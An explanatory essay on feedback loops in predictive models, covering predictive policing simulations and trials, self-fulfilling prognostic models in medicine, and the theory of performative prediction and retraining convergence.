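A real log also contains reported incidents, which arrive from both areas wherever the officer goes. In the model, discovered incidents have weight w_d and reported ones w_r, and the two weights add up to 1. If d and r are the daily rates of discovery and reporting, and x is A's share of visits, the log gains on average

- w_d · d_A · x + w_r · r_A from area A
- w_d · d_B · (1 − x) + w_r · r_B from area B.

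The share stops moving when A's part of the new entries equals x. Rearranging gives a quadratic equation, equivalent to the one that Ensign and colleagues solve:

D · x(1 − x) + w_r · r_A = R · x

Here D = w_d(d_A − d_B) is the weighted gap between the two discovery rates, and R = w_r(r_A + r_B) is the weighted sum of the two reporting rates.

With the Oakland rates and both weights at one half, D is 0.435 and R is 3.255, so the equation becomes 0.435x² + 2.82x = 1.845. Its only root between 0 and 1 is 0.599, so without any decay the first area settles at 59.9% of visits, about three points too many. Other weights give these results:

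| Weight on discovered incidents | Long-run share of visits to the first area |
|---|---|
| 0 | 56.7% (correct) |
| 0.1 | 57.0% |
| 0.5 | 59.9% |
| 0.9 | 77.6% |
| 1 | 100% |

Reports from the public greatly weaken the feedback loop. Even when they have a weight of one tenth, a fifth of the visits go to the second area, so a complete runaway requires a log that contains only crimes officers discovered themselves. A complete runaway is therefore most plausible for offences like drug possession, which have no victim to call the police, and least plausible for burglary or car theft.

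But the milder error may be harder to notice. At equal weights, the first area receives 59.9% of visits and accounts for 59.9% of logged incidents. An analyst who compares the forecast with the log would find that they match exactly, as they would at any of the other weights.

Ensign and colleagues also simulated PredPol's algorithm on the same pair of areas, retraining it each day on the previous 180 days of incidents. They ran 300 simulations of one year each. When they trained the algorithm only on incidents that police discovered, the share of patrols sent to each area varied wildly between runs and did not settle at the correct value. The problem remained when they added reported incidents to the training data.

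### Discarding discoveries in proportion to patrols

If crime is equal everywhere, an area with 90% of the patrols will supply 90% of the discoveries. In their repair, the analyst corrects for this by discarding 90% of the discoveries from that area and 10% of those from the other. Out of 100 discoveries, 90 come from the first area and 10 from the second, and the analyst keeps 9 from each.

The same cancellation works when crime rates differ. If x is A's share of visits, and λ_A and λ_B are the chances of finding a crime on a visit to A and B, then A's entries now grow at the rate x · λ_A · (1 − x) and B's at (1 − x) · λ_B · x. Both rates contain the factor x(1 − x), so new entries arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B however the officer divides the visits. Inverse propensity weighting, which weights each incident in inverse proportion to the patrol rate, has the same effect without discarding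 data. Reported incidents don't need to be discarded, because patrols don't produce them.

In the simulations, the repaired urns converged on the correct shares, and PredPol's forecasts, though still noisy, fluctuated around them. A police force could apply the method without access to the software's internals, because the method only filters the input data. But the force would need a log that marks each incident as discovered or reported.

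The method also needs some patrols in every box. If officers go only to the boxes with the highest rates, there are no discoveries from the other boxes to keep, just as a bank with a strict cut-off has no borrowers below it.

The repair restores the rate of incidents, which matches the rate of crime only if discovery and reporting track crime. Suppose drug use is equally common in areas A and B, but people in A use drugs on the street and people in B use them at home, so an officer in A discovers twice as much per visit. The repaired log then settles with two thirds of its incidents in A. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solutions might stop working if discovery and reporting don't track crime.

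The repair also leaves the target unchanged. Ensign and colleagues aim to give each area the same share of police as it has of crime. Suppose A has 60 crimes a month, of which a regular patrol would prevent 5%, and B has 40, of which it would prevent 20%. A patrol would prevent three crimes in A or eight in B, yet a force that patrols in proportion to crime would spend most of its time in A. The force can accurately predict where crime happens, but it needs to know how much crime a patrol would prevent, just as the waiter who predicts tips needs to know how much good service adds to them.

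### The Los Angeles trials

Mohler and colleagues published randomised trials in 2015 that measured the effect of patrols on crime. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) summarises those trials and adds an analysis of arrests. Brantingham and Mohler had a stake in the findings because they had co-written the 2015 paper, which also set out PredPol's algorithm.

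The trials ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet by 500 feet, to patrol when they had time. The boxes came from either the algorithm or a police analyst, chosen at random, and the officers didn't know which. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

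At the average amount of patrol time, reported crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% with the analysts'. Only the first fall was statistically significant, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better than the analysts. Kent Police, the first British force to test the technology, later cancelled its contract with PredPol and said it had been "challenging" to show that the program reduced crime.

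The arrest data show no sign that the algorithm changed who was arrested. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Total arrests in each division were also unchanged, except for a slight fall of borderline significance in one division.

But inside the boxes, officers made about twice as many arrests on the algorithm's days as on the analysts' days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to higher crime in the boxes the algorithm chose. Arrests per recorded crime were 7.0% on analysts' days and 5.6% on the algorithm's days in North Hollywood, 10.3% and 10.7% in Southwest, and 14.9% and 8.5% in Foothill. Only the difference in Foothill was significant.

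This is reassuring about the immediate effect, but the trials did not test for a slow feedback loop. The same divisions switched between the two kinds of map from day to day, so any gradual distortion of the record would have affected both. The algorithm also learned from crimes that victims mostly report themselves, so the extra arrests had little chance to influence later forecasts. If a force trained a similar model on arrests, that doubling is the kind of signal that would start a loop. Brantingham and colleagues write that pessimism may be warranted for models that use arrests or crimes where officers have discretion. They add that their comparison can't show whether arrests were biased under both kinds of map.

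### Bogotá and Baltimore

Training only on victims' reports weakens the loop but leaves the model dependent on who reports. Akpinar and colleagues studied this in 2021 with simulated crime in Bogotá. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes how they generated synthetic crimes, adjusted them to each district's rate of victimisation, and then removed some according to how often victims there reported crimes to the police. Two forecasting models predicted too few hot spots in districts with low reporting, whatever the true level of crime. The study did not simulate patrols, so this error came entirely from the reports.

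Semsar and colleagues combined patrols and residents' reports in a simulation of Baltimore that used the city's real crime records. They ran each of eight settings 20 times over 300 days. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a given crime there, so two officers together had a 75% chance. In half the settings, residents also reported 40% of crimes. The settings also varied in the number of officers (40 or 400) and the crimes included (all crimes or only aggravated assaults).

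They compared PredPol's algorithm with hot-spot policing, the older practice of sending officers wherever recent crimes are densest. They simulated that practice with density maps based on a month or a year of data. Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. In five settings, it also had the smallest gap between the average shares of police sent to Black and white neighbourhoods.

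PredPol's advantage seemed to be shrinking. On the last day, the density map with a year of data detected the most crime in six of the eight settings. Inequality between individual neighbourhoods grew in all eight settings under PredPol, but in three under that map. A police force that ran a short trial might therefore choose the system that would do worse later.

The direction of the loop depended on which crimes PredPol used. With aggravated assaults, patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods, as the Oakland results would suggest, but with all crimes they drifted towards white ones in most settings. A check for growing bias against one group could therefore miss a loop that shifts patrols towards another.

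The simulation treats the city's crime database as a complete list of crimes, so the researchers could calculate the share that officers detected. A real police force knows how many crimes its officers detected but not how many occurred. The researchers also used the same reporting rate everywhere, despite the Bogotá findings, and assumed that police presence doesn't deter crime.

### Avon and Somerset

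Avon and Somerset Police, the British force that covers Bristol and the surrounding region, built at least 23 predictive models. Most of those in the published records score people rather than places. For their joint Liberty Investigates and WIRED investigation, *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*, Wilding and Burgess obtained more than 36,000 performance scores for 13 models from 2017 to 2024 and passed them to Eticas, a firm that audits AI systems.

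Eticas found that most of the models had low precision, meaning that a high proportion of their alarms were false. The precision of a model meant to predict burglars stayed below 10% for more than three years. The force replied that it had never deployed that model and that an automated process had kept producing scores from an old file. Eticas also criticised the force's check for racial bias, which compared the average scores of white people and people of colour. Equal averages don't show that a model makes equally good predictions for both groups.

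*Predictive Data Science Models* (Avon and Somerset Police, 2025) reports that the force's general model of reoffending has an accuracy of 99.2% and a precision of 75.5%, but a recall of only 33.9%. The accuracy figure can mislead because reoffending, like loan default, is rare. The figures imply that about 1% of the people assessed reoffend, so a model that never flagged anyone would still be 99.0% accurate.

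The table also gives the same model a Matthews correlation coefficient, a combined measure of classification quality, of 0.71, but the other three figures imply about 0.50 if they come from the same cases. The model for violent reoffending by adults has a precision of 98.5% and a recall of 99.6%, which would be extraordinary for a real forecast of human behaviour. One possible explanation is that its inputs already contained information about the outcome.

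All these scores compare predictions with police records. If officers watch flagged people more closely, they will catch more of those people's offences, and precision will rise even if flagged people offend no more than others. People the model did not flag may also offend without being caught, which would make true recall lower than recorded recall. Eticas's review could therefore show that the model predicted the recorded outcome poorly, but it could not separate offending from police attention. The published findings do not show that a feedback loop caused the poor scores.

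Staff noticed one failure because they had information that the models lacked. The force had also built models for Bristol City Council that scored children's risk of sexual or criminal exploitation. Gary Davies, who led the joint project, recalled that most of the highest-scoring children already had social workers, so the scores gave staff little new information. The police later stopped using the council's data and relied on their own records of victims and offenders. Council staff then found that some recent victims of sexual offences scored below people who had committed burglaries, and that girls they knew were being exploited did not appear on the lists.

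The council stopped using both models in 2023. The Bristol Cable's *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects* (2026) reports that neither the council nor the police appears to hold a record of why. Independent reviewers also could not find the source code or the list of variables, so nobody can now work out which children the models missed.

### How much rests on simulation

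Critics can fairly object that the runaway loop has been shown mainly in simulations. As The Markup (2021) pointed out, the Oakland study did not use forecasts that a police force had received. The Markup analysed real PredPol forecasts for 38 American cities and found that they disproportionately targeted low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods, but it could not establish whether officers had gone to the forecast locations. The few police departments that answered said either that they couldn't remember or that no arrests had resulted.

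Officials in Plainfield, New Jersey, said they had never used the forecasts to direct patrols, according to The Markup's *Predictive policing software terrible at predicting crimes* (2023). That rules out a feedback loop there and makes the city an unusually clean test of the forecasts. The Markup's analysis found that fewer than 100 of 23,631 predictions in 2018 matched a recorded crime, according to Futurism's *Minority Report*. Crime in any one small area on any one day is rare, so judging the forecasts fairly would require comparing their success rate with that of areas picked at random.

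A feedback loop runs away only if officers follow the forecasts, their discoveries enter the training data, and their presence adds more incidents to the log than it prevents. The Los Angeles trials support the first condition, since officers recorded the time they spent in the boxes. But the forecasts there relied on crimes that victims mostly report, and reported crime fell. When patrols deter burglars, a box's count falls and the forecast moves elsewhere, which works against a runaway loop. The urn model and the Baltimore simulation leave out deterrence, so they probably overstate the loop for burglary and car theft.

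The objection is weaker for drug possession and similar offences, because officers generate most of the records, and the New York arrests show how much enforcement alone can change them. In 2016 the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, ran a contest that included predicting drug crime from past police data. Still, none of these studies followed a deployed forecast through the patrols it directed, the crimes officers then discovered, and the retraining on those records. That would require a log that separates incidents officers discovered from those reported to them and records which patrols the forecast directed.

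## Medicine: predictions that bring about the outcome they predict

In medicine, a prediction often changes the outcome itself, whereas a patrol forecast can change how much crime the police record on a street without changing how much occurs. A model estimates a patient's chance of dying, a doctor chooses a treatment partly because of that estimate, and the treatment affects whether the patient dies. The hospital then checks the estimate against an outcome that the estimate helped to produce.

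Whether a prediction helps to prevent an outcome or makes it more likely depends on which patients doctors treat. Doctors often give more treatment to patients at high risk. They do this with cholesterol-lowering drugs, for example, so a prediction of a heart attack helps to prevent one. But they may save a scarce or harsh treatment for patients with good prospects, and then a prediction of death makes death more likely. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of small cell lung cancer, where doctors use prognostic scores to spare patients with a poor predicted outcome from treatment that the doctors expect to be futile.

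### How extra deaths can raise the AUC

Van Amsterdam and colleagues define two properties a model can have. It is self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after doctors start acting on it. It is harmful if some group of patients has worse outcomes than under the old treatment policy. A self-fulfilling model can still do good, because the AUC also rises when patients with good prospects do even better.

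Their main example is a medical centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer people with end-stage cancer because it has side effects. Its researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. The centre then gives radiotherapy only to the patients expected to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it helps.

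These figures are invented, and the treatment effect is deliberately large. The centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones, and at first treats them all. Sixty of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survive for six months. The model learns these rates exactly and predicts 60% and 40%. Doctors then stop treating anyone whose predicted survival is below 50%, and survival in the fast group falls to 10%.

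Before the change, 100 patients survived and 100 died, which makes 10,000 pairs of one survivor and one person who died. The model ranked 3,600 of those pairs correctly and tied on 4,800, so its AUC was 0.60. After the change, 70 survived and 130 died. The model ranked 5,400 of the 9,100 pairs correctly and tied on 3,300, so its AUC was 0.77. The model looks much better even though overall survival fell from 50% to 35%, because all 30 extra deaths occurred in the group it had ranked lower.

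### When a model is both harmful and self-fulfilling

The formal result covers a simple setting. The model uses one feature with two possible values, and the earlier treatment policy ignored that feature, so doctors treated either everyone or no one. They now treat only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same. Under these assumptions, treatment changes for exactly one of the two groups. Any change in the AUC must come from that group, so its direction reveals whether those patients did better or worse:

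| Whom doctors treat under the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy centre is in the top row. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if doctors reserve a treatment for patients with good prospects, and the treatment helps every group, the model will be self-fulfilling. If doctors previously treated everyone, using the model is also harmful, because the group that loses the treatment would have benefited from it. These conditions don't depend on the model's accuracy on past data, so a high AUC in a validation study offers no protection.

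A harmful self-fulfilling model can also arise in the bottom row, if doctors start giving high-risk patients a treatment that harms them. This is less likely, because regulators usually approve treatments only after trials show an average benefit, but a treatment that works on average can still harm a subgroup.

The researchers also calculated results for many combinations of baseline risk and treatment effect. They found harmful self-fulfilling models even when the treatment helped on average and its effects were not extreme. In some cases, the AUC rose by more than 0.1. These calculations use the same two-group setting, so they show that the conditions are ordinary but not how often they occur in real hospitals.

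### Calibration before and after

In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would reveal a change that the AUC does not show. The model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 10% survive.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose a model is calibrated on past data and is still calibrated after doctors begin to use it. If it predicts 40% survival for a group, then 40% survived under the old policy and 40% survive under the new one. Either doctors treat the group as they did before, or the change in treatment makes no difference to survival. The researchers conclude that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions, even though continued calibration is usually read as success.

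A hospital that finds poor calibration will often update the model. At the radiotherapy centre, developers would lower the predicted survival rate for fast-growing tumours from 40% to 10%. Doctors would keep withholding treatment, 10% of these patients would still survive, and the new model would pass every later calibration check. Survival would be no worse than the year before, because the baseline would already include the harm.

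*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen with venovenous ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In the paper's hypothetical example, a hospital does not offer ECMO to patients with a predicted survival below 10%, because the therapy is demanding and has serious complications. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts 9% survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. From 2020 to 2025 the hospital denies such patients ECMO, and more of them die. Developers then retrain the model on those deaths, and its prediction falls to 0%. If ECMO technology has improved by then, the hospital won't find out that these patients could now survive, because none of them receive it.

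### How much depends on the assumptions

The table of AUC changes doesn't hold if past treatment was mixed, as it usually is. Two more hypothetical cancer centres again have equal numbers of patients with slow-growing and fast-growing tumours, and their doctors used to treat half of each group at random. Both centres now treat all the patients with slow-growing tumours and none of the others, so the number of treatments stays the same.

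At the first centre, treatment raises survival from 40% to 60% for slow-growing tumours and from 30% to 40% for fast-growing ones. After the model is introduced, overall survival rises from 42.5% to 45% and the AUC rises from 0.58 to 0.65. At the second centre, treatment raises survival from 50% to 60% for slow-growing tumours and from 20% to 40% for fast-growing ones. Overall survival there falls from 42.5% to 40%, while the AUC rises from 0.63 to 0.71. Patients with fast-growing tumours fare worse at both centres, and the AUC rises by a similar amount at both, even though overall survival improves at the first and declines at the second.

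The calibration theorem also weakens when the model uses more than a single binary feature, because different kinds of patient can then share a prediction. Suppose half the patients with a predicted survival of 40% are young and half are old. Doctors stop treating both groups, and survival falls from 50% to 30% among the young but rises from 30% to 50% among the old, for whom the treatment was too harsh. The average is still 40%, so the model stays calibrated even though survival in each group has changed by 20 percentage points.

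*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) describes a similar limit for net benefit, which weighs necessary treatments against unnecessary ones. If a model is perfectly calibrated, meaning its predictions match observed frequencies at every predicted value, using it should do no worse overall than treating everyone or no one, but it can still do worse within subgroups. Even the overall guarantee concerns recorded outcomes and doesn't account for treatment changing them. The radiotherapy model was perfectly calibrated on past records, and acting on it still caused 30 deaths. The paper adds that analysts usually can't confirm calibration at every value, because a model with numerical inputs often gives each patient a unique prediction.

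Van Amsterdam and colleagues acknowledge that their setting is narrow, and they leave continuous features and mixed past policies to later work. They recommend using their table only to look for harm after a hospital has deployed a model without a proper evaluation, not to evaluate new models. Even outside their setting, neither a steady AUC nor steady calibration shows that patients have benefited. Establishing harm requires more information about who received treatment and how it affected them.

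### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Balcarcel and colleagues also consider the opposite case, in which a model appears less accurate because its predictions led to effective treatment. Their example model predicts whether the blood pressure of a patient with sepsis on a general ward will drop dangerously within six hours. When the predicted probability is high, doctors give the patient fluids and hydrocortisone. If the treatment prevents the drop, the evaluation counts a useful warning as a false alarm.

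In a hypothetical ward, 100 patients have a 40% risk of septic shock and another 100 have a 10% risk. The model identifies both groups correctly, which gives it an AUC of 0.70. Doctors then treat the high-risk group, and its rate also falls to 10%. The treatment prevents 30 cases of shock, but the model's AUC drops to 0.50, the same as random guessing.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulates this effect with a published model based on health records. The researchers took patients whom the model had flagged but who had received no intervention, assigned some of them a simulated one, and removed some of the bad outcomes among those patients, as if the intervention had worked. As interventions became more frequent and more effective, the measured AUC fell substantially, although the model and its real predictive ability did not change. The design makes the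 AUC fall by turning correct warnings into apparent mistakes, but the simulation shows that the fall can be large enough for a hospital to abandon a model that works.

Retraining the model could do more damage than ignoring the fall. *Treatment use in prognostic model research*, a systematic review of cardiovascular studies, explains that a model built on patients who received preventive treatment will underestimate the risk for people who go without it. On the invented ward, a retrained model would predict a 10% risk for everyone. If doctors then stopped treating the patients it no longer flagged, the cases of shock that treatment had been preventing would return.

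A low score can also mean that a model is bad. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals deployed, had an AUC of only 0.63 at a large academic centre and missed two thirds of patients with sepsis. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that successful treatment could contribute to results like this. Suppose 100 patients would develop sepsis without a warning. The model flags 60 of them, and treatment prevents 40 of those cases. Sixty patients still develop sepsis, including the 40 the model did not flag, so it appears to miss two thirds of cases even though it flagged 60 of the original 100 patients.

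That arithmetic shows only that the explanation is possible. To test it, an analyst would need to know which alerts doctors saw and how they responded. Balcarcel and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how closely doctors follow a model's recommendations. The apparent decline may be a sign of success if doctors follow them closely and the predicted events then become rare, but if doctors ignore the alerts, successful treatment can't explain it.

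### Predicting death and choosing treatment

The radiotherapy centre's model predicted survival correctly on past data, so it failed because its objective did not match the centre's goal. The centre wanted patients to do better, but the specified objective was survival under the treatment patients had received in the past. The decision rule then assumed that the patients most likely to survive would gain most from treatment.

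To see the difference, suppose that 55 of the 100 patients with slow-growing tumours would live for six months without radiotherapy. Treatment then adds five percentage points to their survival, compared with 30 points for patients with fast-growing tumours. If the centre can treat only 100 people, its options look like this:

| Whom the centre treats | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | Overall survival | Model's AUC |
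|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (for comparison) | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Only slow-growing | 60% | 10% | 35% | 0.77 |
| Only fast-growing | 55% | 40% | 47.5% | 0.58 |

The best use of the 100 places gives the model its lowest AUC. If the centre judged policies by how well the model's predictions matched the outcomes, it would choose the policy that results in 25 more deaths.

A high risk of death doesn't consistently indicate how much treatment will help. Balcarcel and colleagues compare two kinds of patient who might both have a high risk of dying on ECMO. A mortality score can be the same for both, but the therapy may well be futile for someone with end-stage heart failure who can't have a transplant, while it may be worth giving, despite the risk, to someone who has already had a transplant.

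Predictions can also perpetuate past inequality. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that if one group of patients has historically received worse care, an accurate model will predict worse outcomes for that group. Doctors who then withhold an effective treatment because of those predictions continue the earlier neglect, and the resulting deaths match what the model predicted.

Developers can choose a better target by predicting what would happen to a patient under each available treatment, which Balcarcel and colleagues call prediction under intervention. This requires data from randomised trials, or ordinary records and the assumption that they include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. That is a strong assumption in intensive care, where doctors often act on things they see at the bedside and never write down. Even this target may leave out part of the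 goal. For example, palliative radiotherapy is mainly meant to relieve symptoms, which six-month survival doesn't measure.

### Cardiac arrest: when treatment stops

Many patients who reach hospital after a cardiac arrest remain in a coma and depend on life support. If doctors expect little recovery, they and the family may decide to withdraw life support, and the patient usually dies. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients*, a retrospective study, found that almost all deaths from brain injury in its cohort followed withdrawal of care. Doctors also limited treatment early for about a third of the patients whose prognosis was indeterminate.

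Mertens illustrates the difficulty with two imaginary patients, Avery and Blake. Doctors predict a poor outcome for both and withdraw life support, and both die. Avery would have died anyway, so the prediction changed only how Avery died, which Mertens calls an operative self-fulfilling prophecy. Blake would have survived without severe disability, so the prediction changed the outcome itself, which she calls a transformative one. The hospital's records are the same for both patients, and its doctors would learn of a mistake only if a patient unexpectedly kept breathing after they removed the ventilator.

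This also affects how to read reports that a prognostic test makes no false predictions of a poor outcome. *Use of Prognostication Instruments* cites a large study in which any two types of unfavourable test result together had a false-positive rate of 0%. This rate is strong evidence for the tests if doctors continued treatment regardless of the results. If they withdrew treatment from patients with unfavourable results, the rate would be close to zero even if the tests were poor.

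In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) chose the right target for this decision, a patient's chance of recovery if life support continues. They studied 2,497 adults admitted to one American centre in a coma after cardiac arrest between 2010 and 2022. The outcome was clear for 1,068 of them, of whom 726 regained consciousness and left hospital alive and 342 did not recover. The other 1,429 had no usable outcome, because 867 died after life support was withdrawn and 562 had organ failure or another arrest before anyone could assess their recovery.

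For each of these 1,429 patients, three to five experts had read a case summary without identifying details. They estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and survived to leave hospital if treatment had continued, choosing from seven ranges between "no chance" and "more likely than not". To compare models, the researchers used standard accuracy scores for patients with known outcomes, including the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. For the rest, they measured the average gap between the model's prediction and the experts' mean estimate.

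| Neural network | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderately aligned with experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strongly aligned with experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The three networks have nearly identical AUCs but make very different predictions. The one trained only on known outcomes saw a group in which 68% recovered, and its predictions for the remaining patients differed from the experts' estimates by an average of 41 percentage points. The strongly aligned network came close to the experts' estimates by predicting low chances of recovery for nearly everyone, including people who did recover. Its Brier score of 0.407 is worse than the 0.25 it would get by giving every patient a 50% chance. A hospital that compared only AUCs would have no reason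 to prefer any of the three, even though doctors make life support decisions at very low probabilities, where differences in the predicted chance matter most.

A difference that can't be seen in the hospital's log can therefore be seen in the expert judgments. These cases are also very uncertain. The experts all put the chance of recovery at 1% or less for 518 patients and above 1% for 225, but they disagreed about whether it was above 1% for the other 686, nearly half of the total.

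The experts' disagreement affects how to interpret a figure from the earlier study that collected their judgments, *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*. It reports that 38 international experts reviewed 1,431 patients who died after doctors limited or withdrew life support, and that 913 of them (63.8%) "were believed to have had a chance of recovery". In the data that Shen and colleagues used, at least one expert gave a chance above 1% for 911 patients. The two counts are so close that the 913 probably include many patients on whom the experts disagreed. The 63.8% figure does not show that two thirds of those who died would have recovered.

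The experts' judgments also can't establish what would have happened to any one patient. Shen and colleagues treat them as a record of expert belief, and say that a model that agrees with them more closely hasn't necessarily found the true probabilities. The experts may share the pessimism being studied, since they presumably learned to judge these cases in hospitals that withdraw treatment.

The study's appendix reports results for models trained on the assumption that none of the 1,429 patients would have recovered, an extreme form of the self-fulfilling prophecy. With XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, the average gap from the experts' estimates was 0.140, compared with 0.164 when the model was trained on the experts' own average estimates. The other two standard methods showed the same pattern. Most of the experts' estimates were very low, so a model can score well on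 this measure by being pessimistic about everyone, whether or not it can identify the patients who might have recovered. The pessimistic XGBoost model did have a worse Brier score on known outcomes, 0.193 compared with 0.173, so using both measures is more informative than using either alone.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. That would stop a model from counting every withdrawal of treatment as proof that the case was hopeless. But giving those outcomes no weight at all would leave only the patients with known outcomes, and the network trained on those patients differed most from the experts. The paper also suggests looking for cases in which doctors continued treatment despite a prediction of a poor outcome, which would supply some of the missing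 outcomes.

Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed such patients prospectively at several centres. Outcomes under continued treatment are better evidence than an expert's estimate because they show who recovers. They apply to patients elsewhere only to the extent that those patients resemble the ones whose treatment continued. Where doctors choose whom to keep treating, the patients they considered hopeless will be the hardest to match with patients whose treatment continued.

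## Retraining until the model fits the data it produces

After the radiotherapy centre's developers updated their model, it passed every later calibration check, because its predictions now matched the deaths that followed from them. Any organisation that keeps retraining a model on its latest data could end up in the same position. In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues proposed a mathematical framework for studying when retraining converges and how good the resulting model is.

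### The distribution map

Machine learning theory usually assumes that data come from one fixed distribution. Performative prediction replaces this distribution with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the data distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The data can change because people change, or only because the dataset covers different people, as when a lender retrains on approved applicants alone.

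Let z be a data point, such as a person's features and outcome, and let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss of model θ on that point. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

The parameters appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the data. A model with the lowest performative risk is performatively optimal.

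Ordinary retraining accounts for only the first of these roles. The developers deploy a model θ₀, collect data from D(θ₀), find the parameters θ₁ that best fit those data, deploy θ₁ and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues call this repeated risk minimisation. Each round treats the latest data as fixed, although deploying the new model will change them. If the process reaches a model that retraining leaves unchanged, that model is performatively stable.

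### A biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Each case has a feature x, either +1 or −1. The model estimates the probability of a positive outcome as 1/2 + θx, but the true probability is 1/2 + μx + εθx, where μ is the effect of the feature itself and ε is the strength of the performative effect. The loss is the squared difference between prediction and outcome.

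To give the coin a setting, imagine a school where half the pupils have x = +1, the other half have x = −1, and a positive outcome means passing an exam. Teachers give more attention to pupils whom the model expects to pass, so predictions partly fulfil themselves. With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.4, retraining goes like this:

| Model | Slope θ | Predicted pass rates | Pass rates that follow | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
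| First model | 0 | 50% and 50% | 60% and 40% | 0.250 |
| After one retraining | 0.100 | 60% and 40% | 64% and 36% | 0.232 |
| After two | 0.140 | 64% and 36% | 65.6% and 34.4% | 0.226 |
| Stable | 0.167 | 66.7% and 33.3% | 66.7% and 33.3% | 0.222 |
| Optimal | 0.500 | 100% and 0% | 80% and 20% | 0.200 |

Each new slope equals the gap that the previous model produced, μ + εθ, where θ is the previous model's slope. The slope therefore stops changing when θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε), or 0.167. At that slope the model is perfectly calibrated.

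To find the optimal slope, the developers would have to minimise the performative risk, 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.5. This model has a lower loss than the stable model but is badly calibrated, since it predicts that everyone in one group will pass and only 80% do. A calibration check would reject it and accept the stable model. Retraining it would lower the slope to 0.3, and further rounds would take it back to 0.167.

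Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2025), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish two ways a model can reduce its loss: learning, which means fitting the existing data better, and steering, which means changing the data. Going from the stable slope to the optimal one worsens the fit to the existing pass rates, which on its own would raise the loss from 0.222 to 0.333. But the new slope also moves the pass rates to 80% and 20%, which lowers the loss to 0.200, so the whole improvement comes from steering.

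The optimal model has a lower loss because the pupils have become more predictable. The overall pass rate is 50% in every row of the table, but the weaker group does worse than under any of the other models. Minimising performative risk can therefore favour models that change people. Training a system on its users' approval can have the same effect.

The same thing happens in a school that moves teaching time towards pupils predicted to do poorly. With ε set to −0.4, a steeper slope narrows the gap between the groups. The stable slope is then 0.071, and 42.9% of the weaker group pass. The optimal slope is 0.056, and 42.2% pass. The optimal slope gives the lowest loss because it understates how badly the weaker pupils will do, so they receive less help and exam results are easier to predict.

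### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated risk minimisation converges to a single stable model if

εβ/γ < 1

Each letter measures one link in the chain from an old model to the next one:

- Sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data distribution can move when the parameters change by one unit. The distance it moves is the amount of probability that has to shift, multiplied by how far it shifts.
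- Smoothness, β, is the most that the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters can change when a data point moves by one unit. If β is large, a small change in the data can pull the fitted parameters a long way.
- Strong convexity, γ, is the minimum curvature of the loss in the parameters. If γ is large, the loss climbs steeply on both sides of the best fit, so the data hold the parameters firmly in place.

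The next model therefore moves at most εβ/γ times as far as the last one did. If this ratio is below 1, the steps keep shrinking. In the coin example, β and γ are both 2 and the sensitivity ε equals the performative strength, so the ratio is 0.4. The slopes of the first three models are 0.167, 0.067 and 0.027 away from the stable value, so each distance is 40% of the one before.

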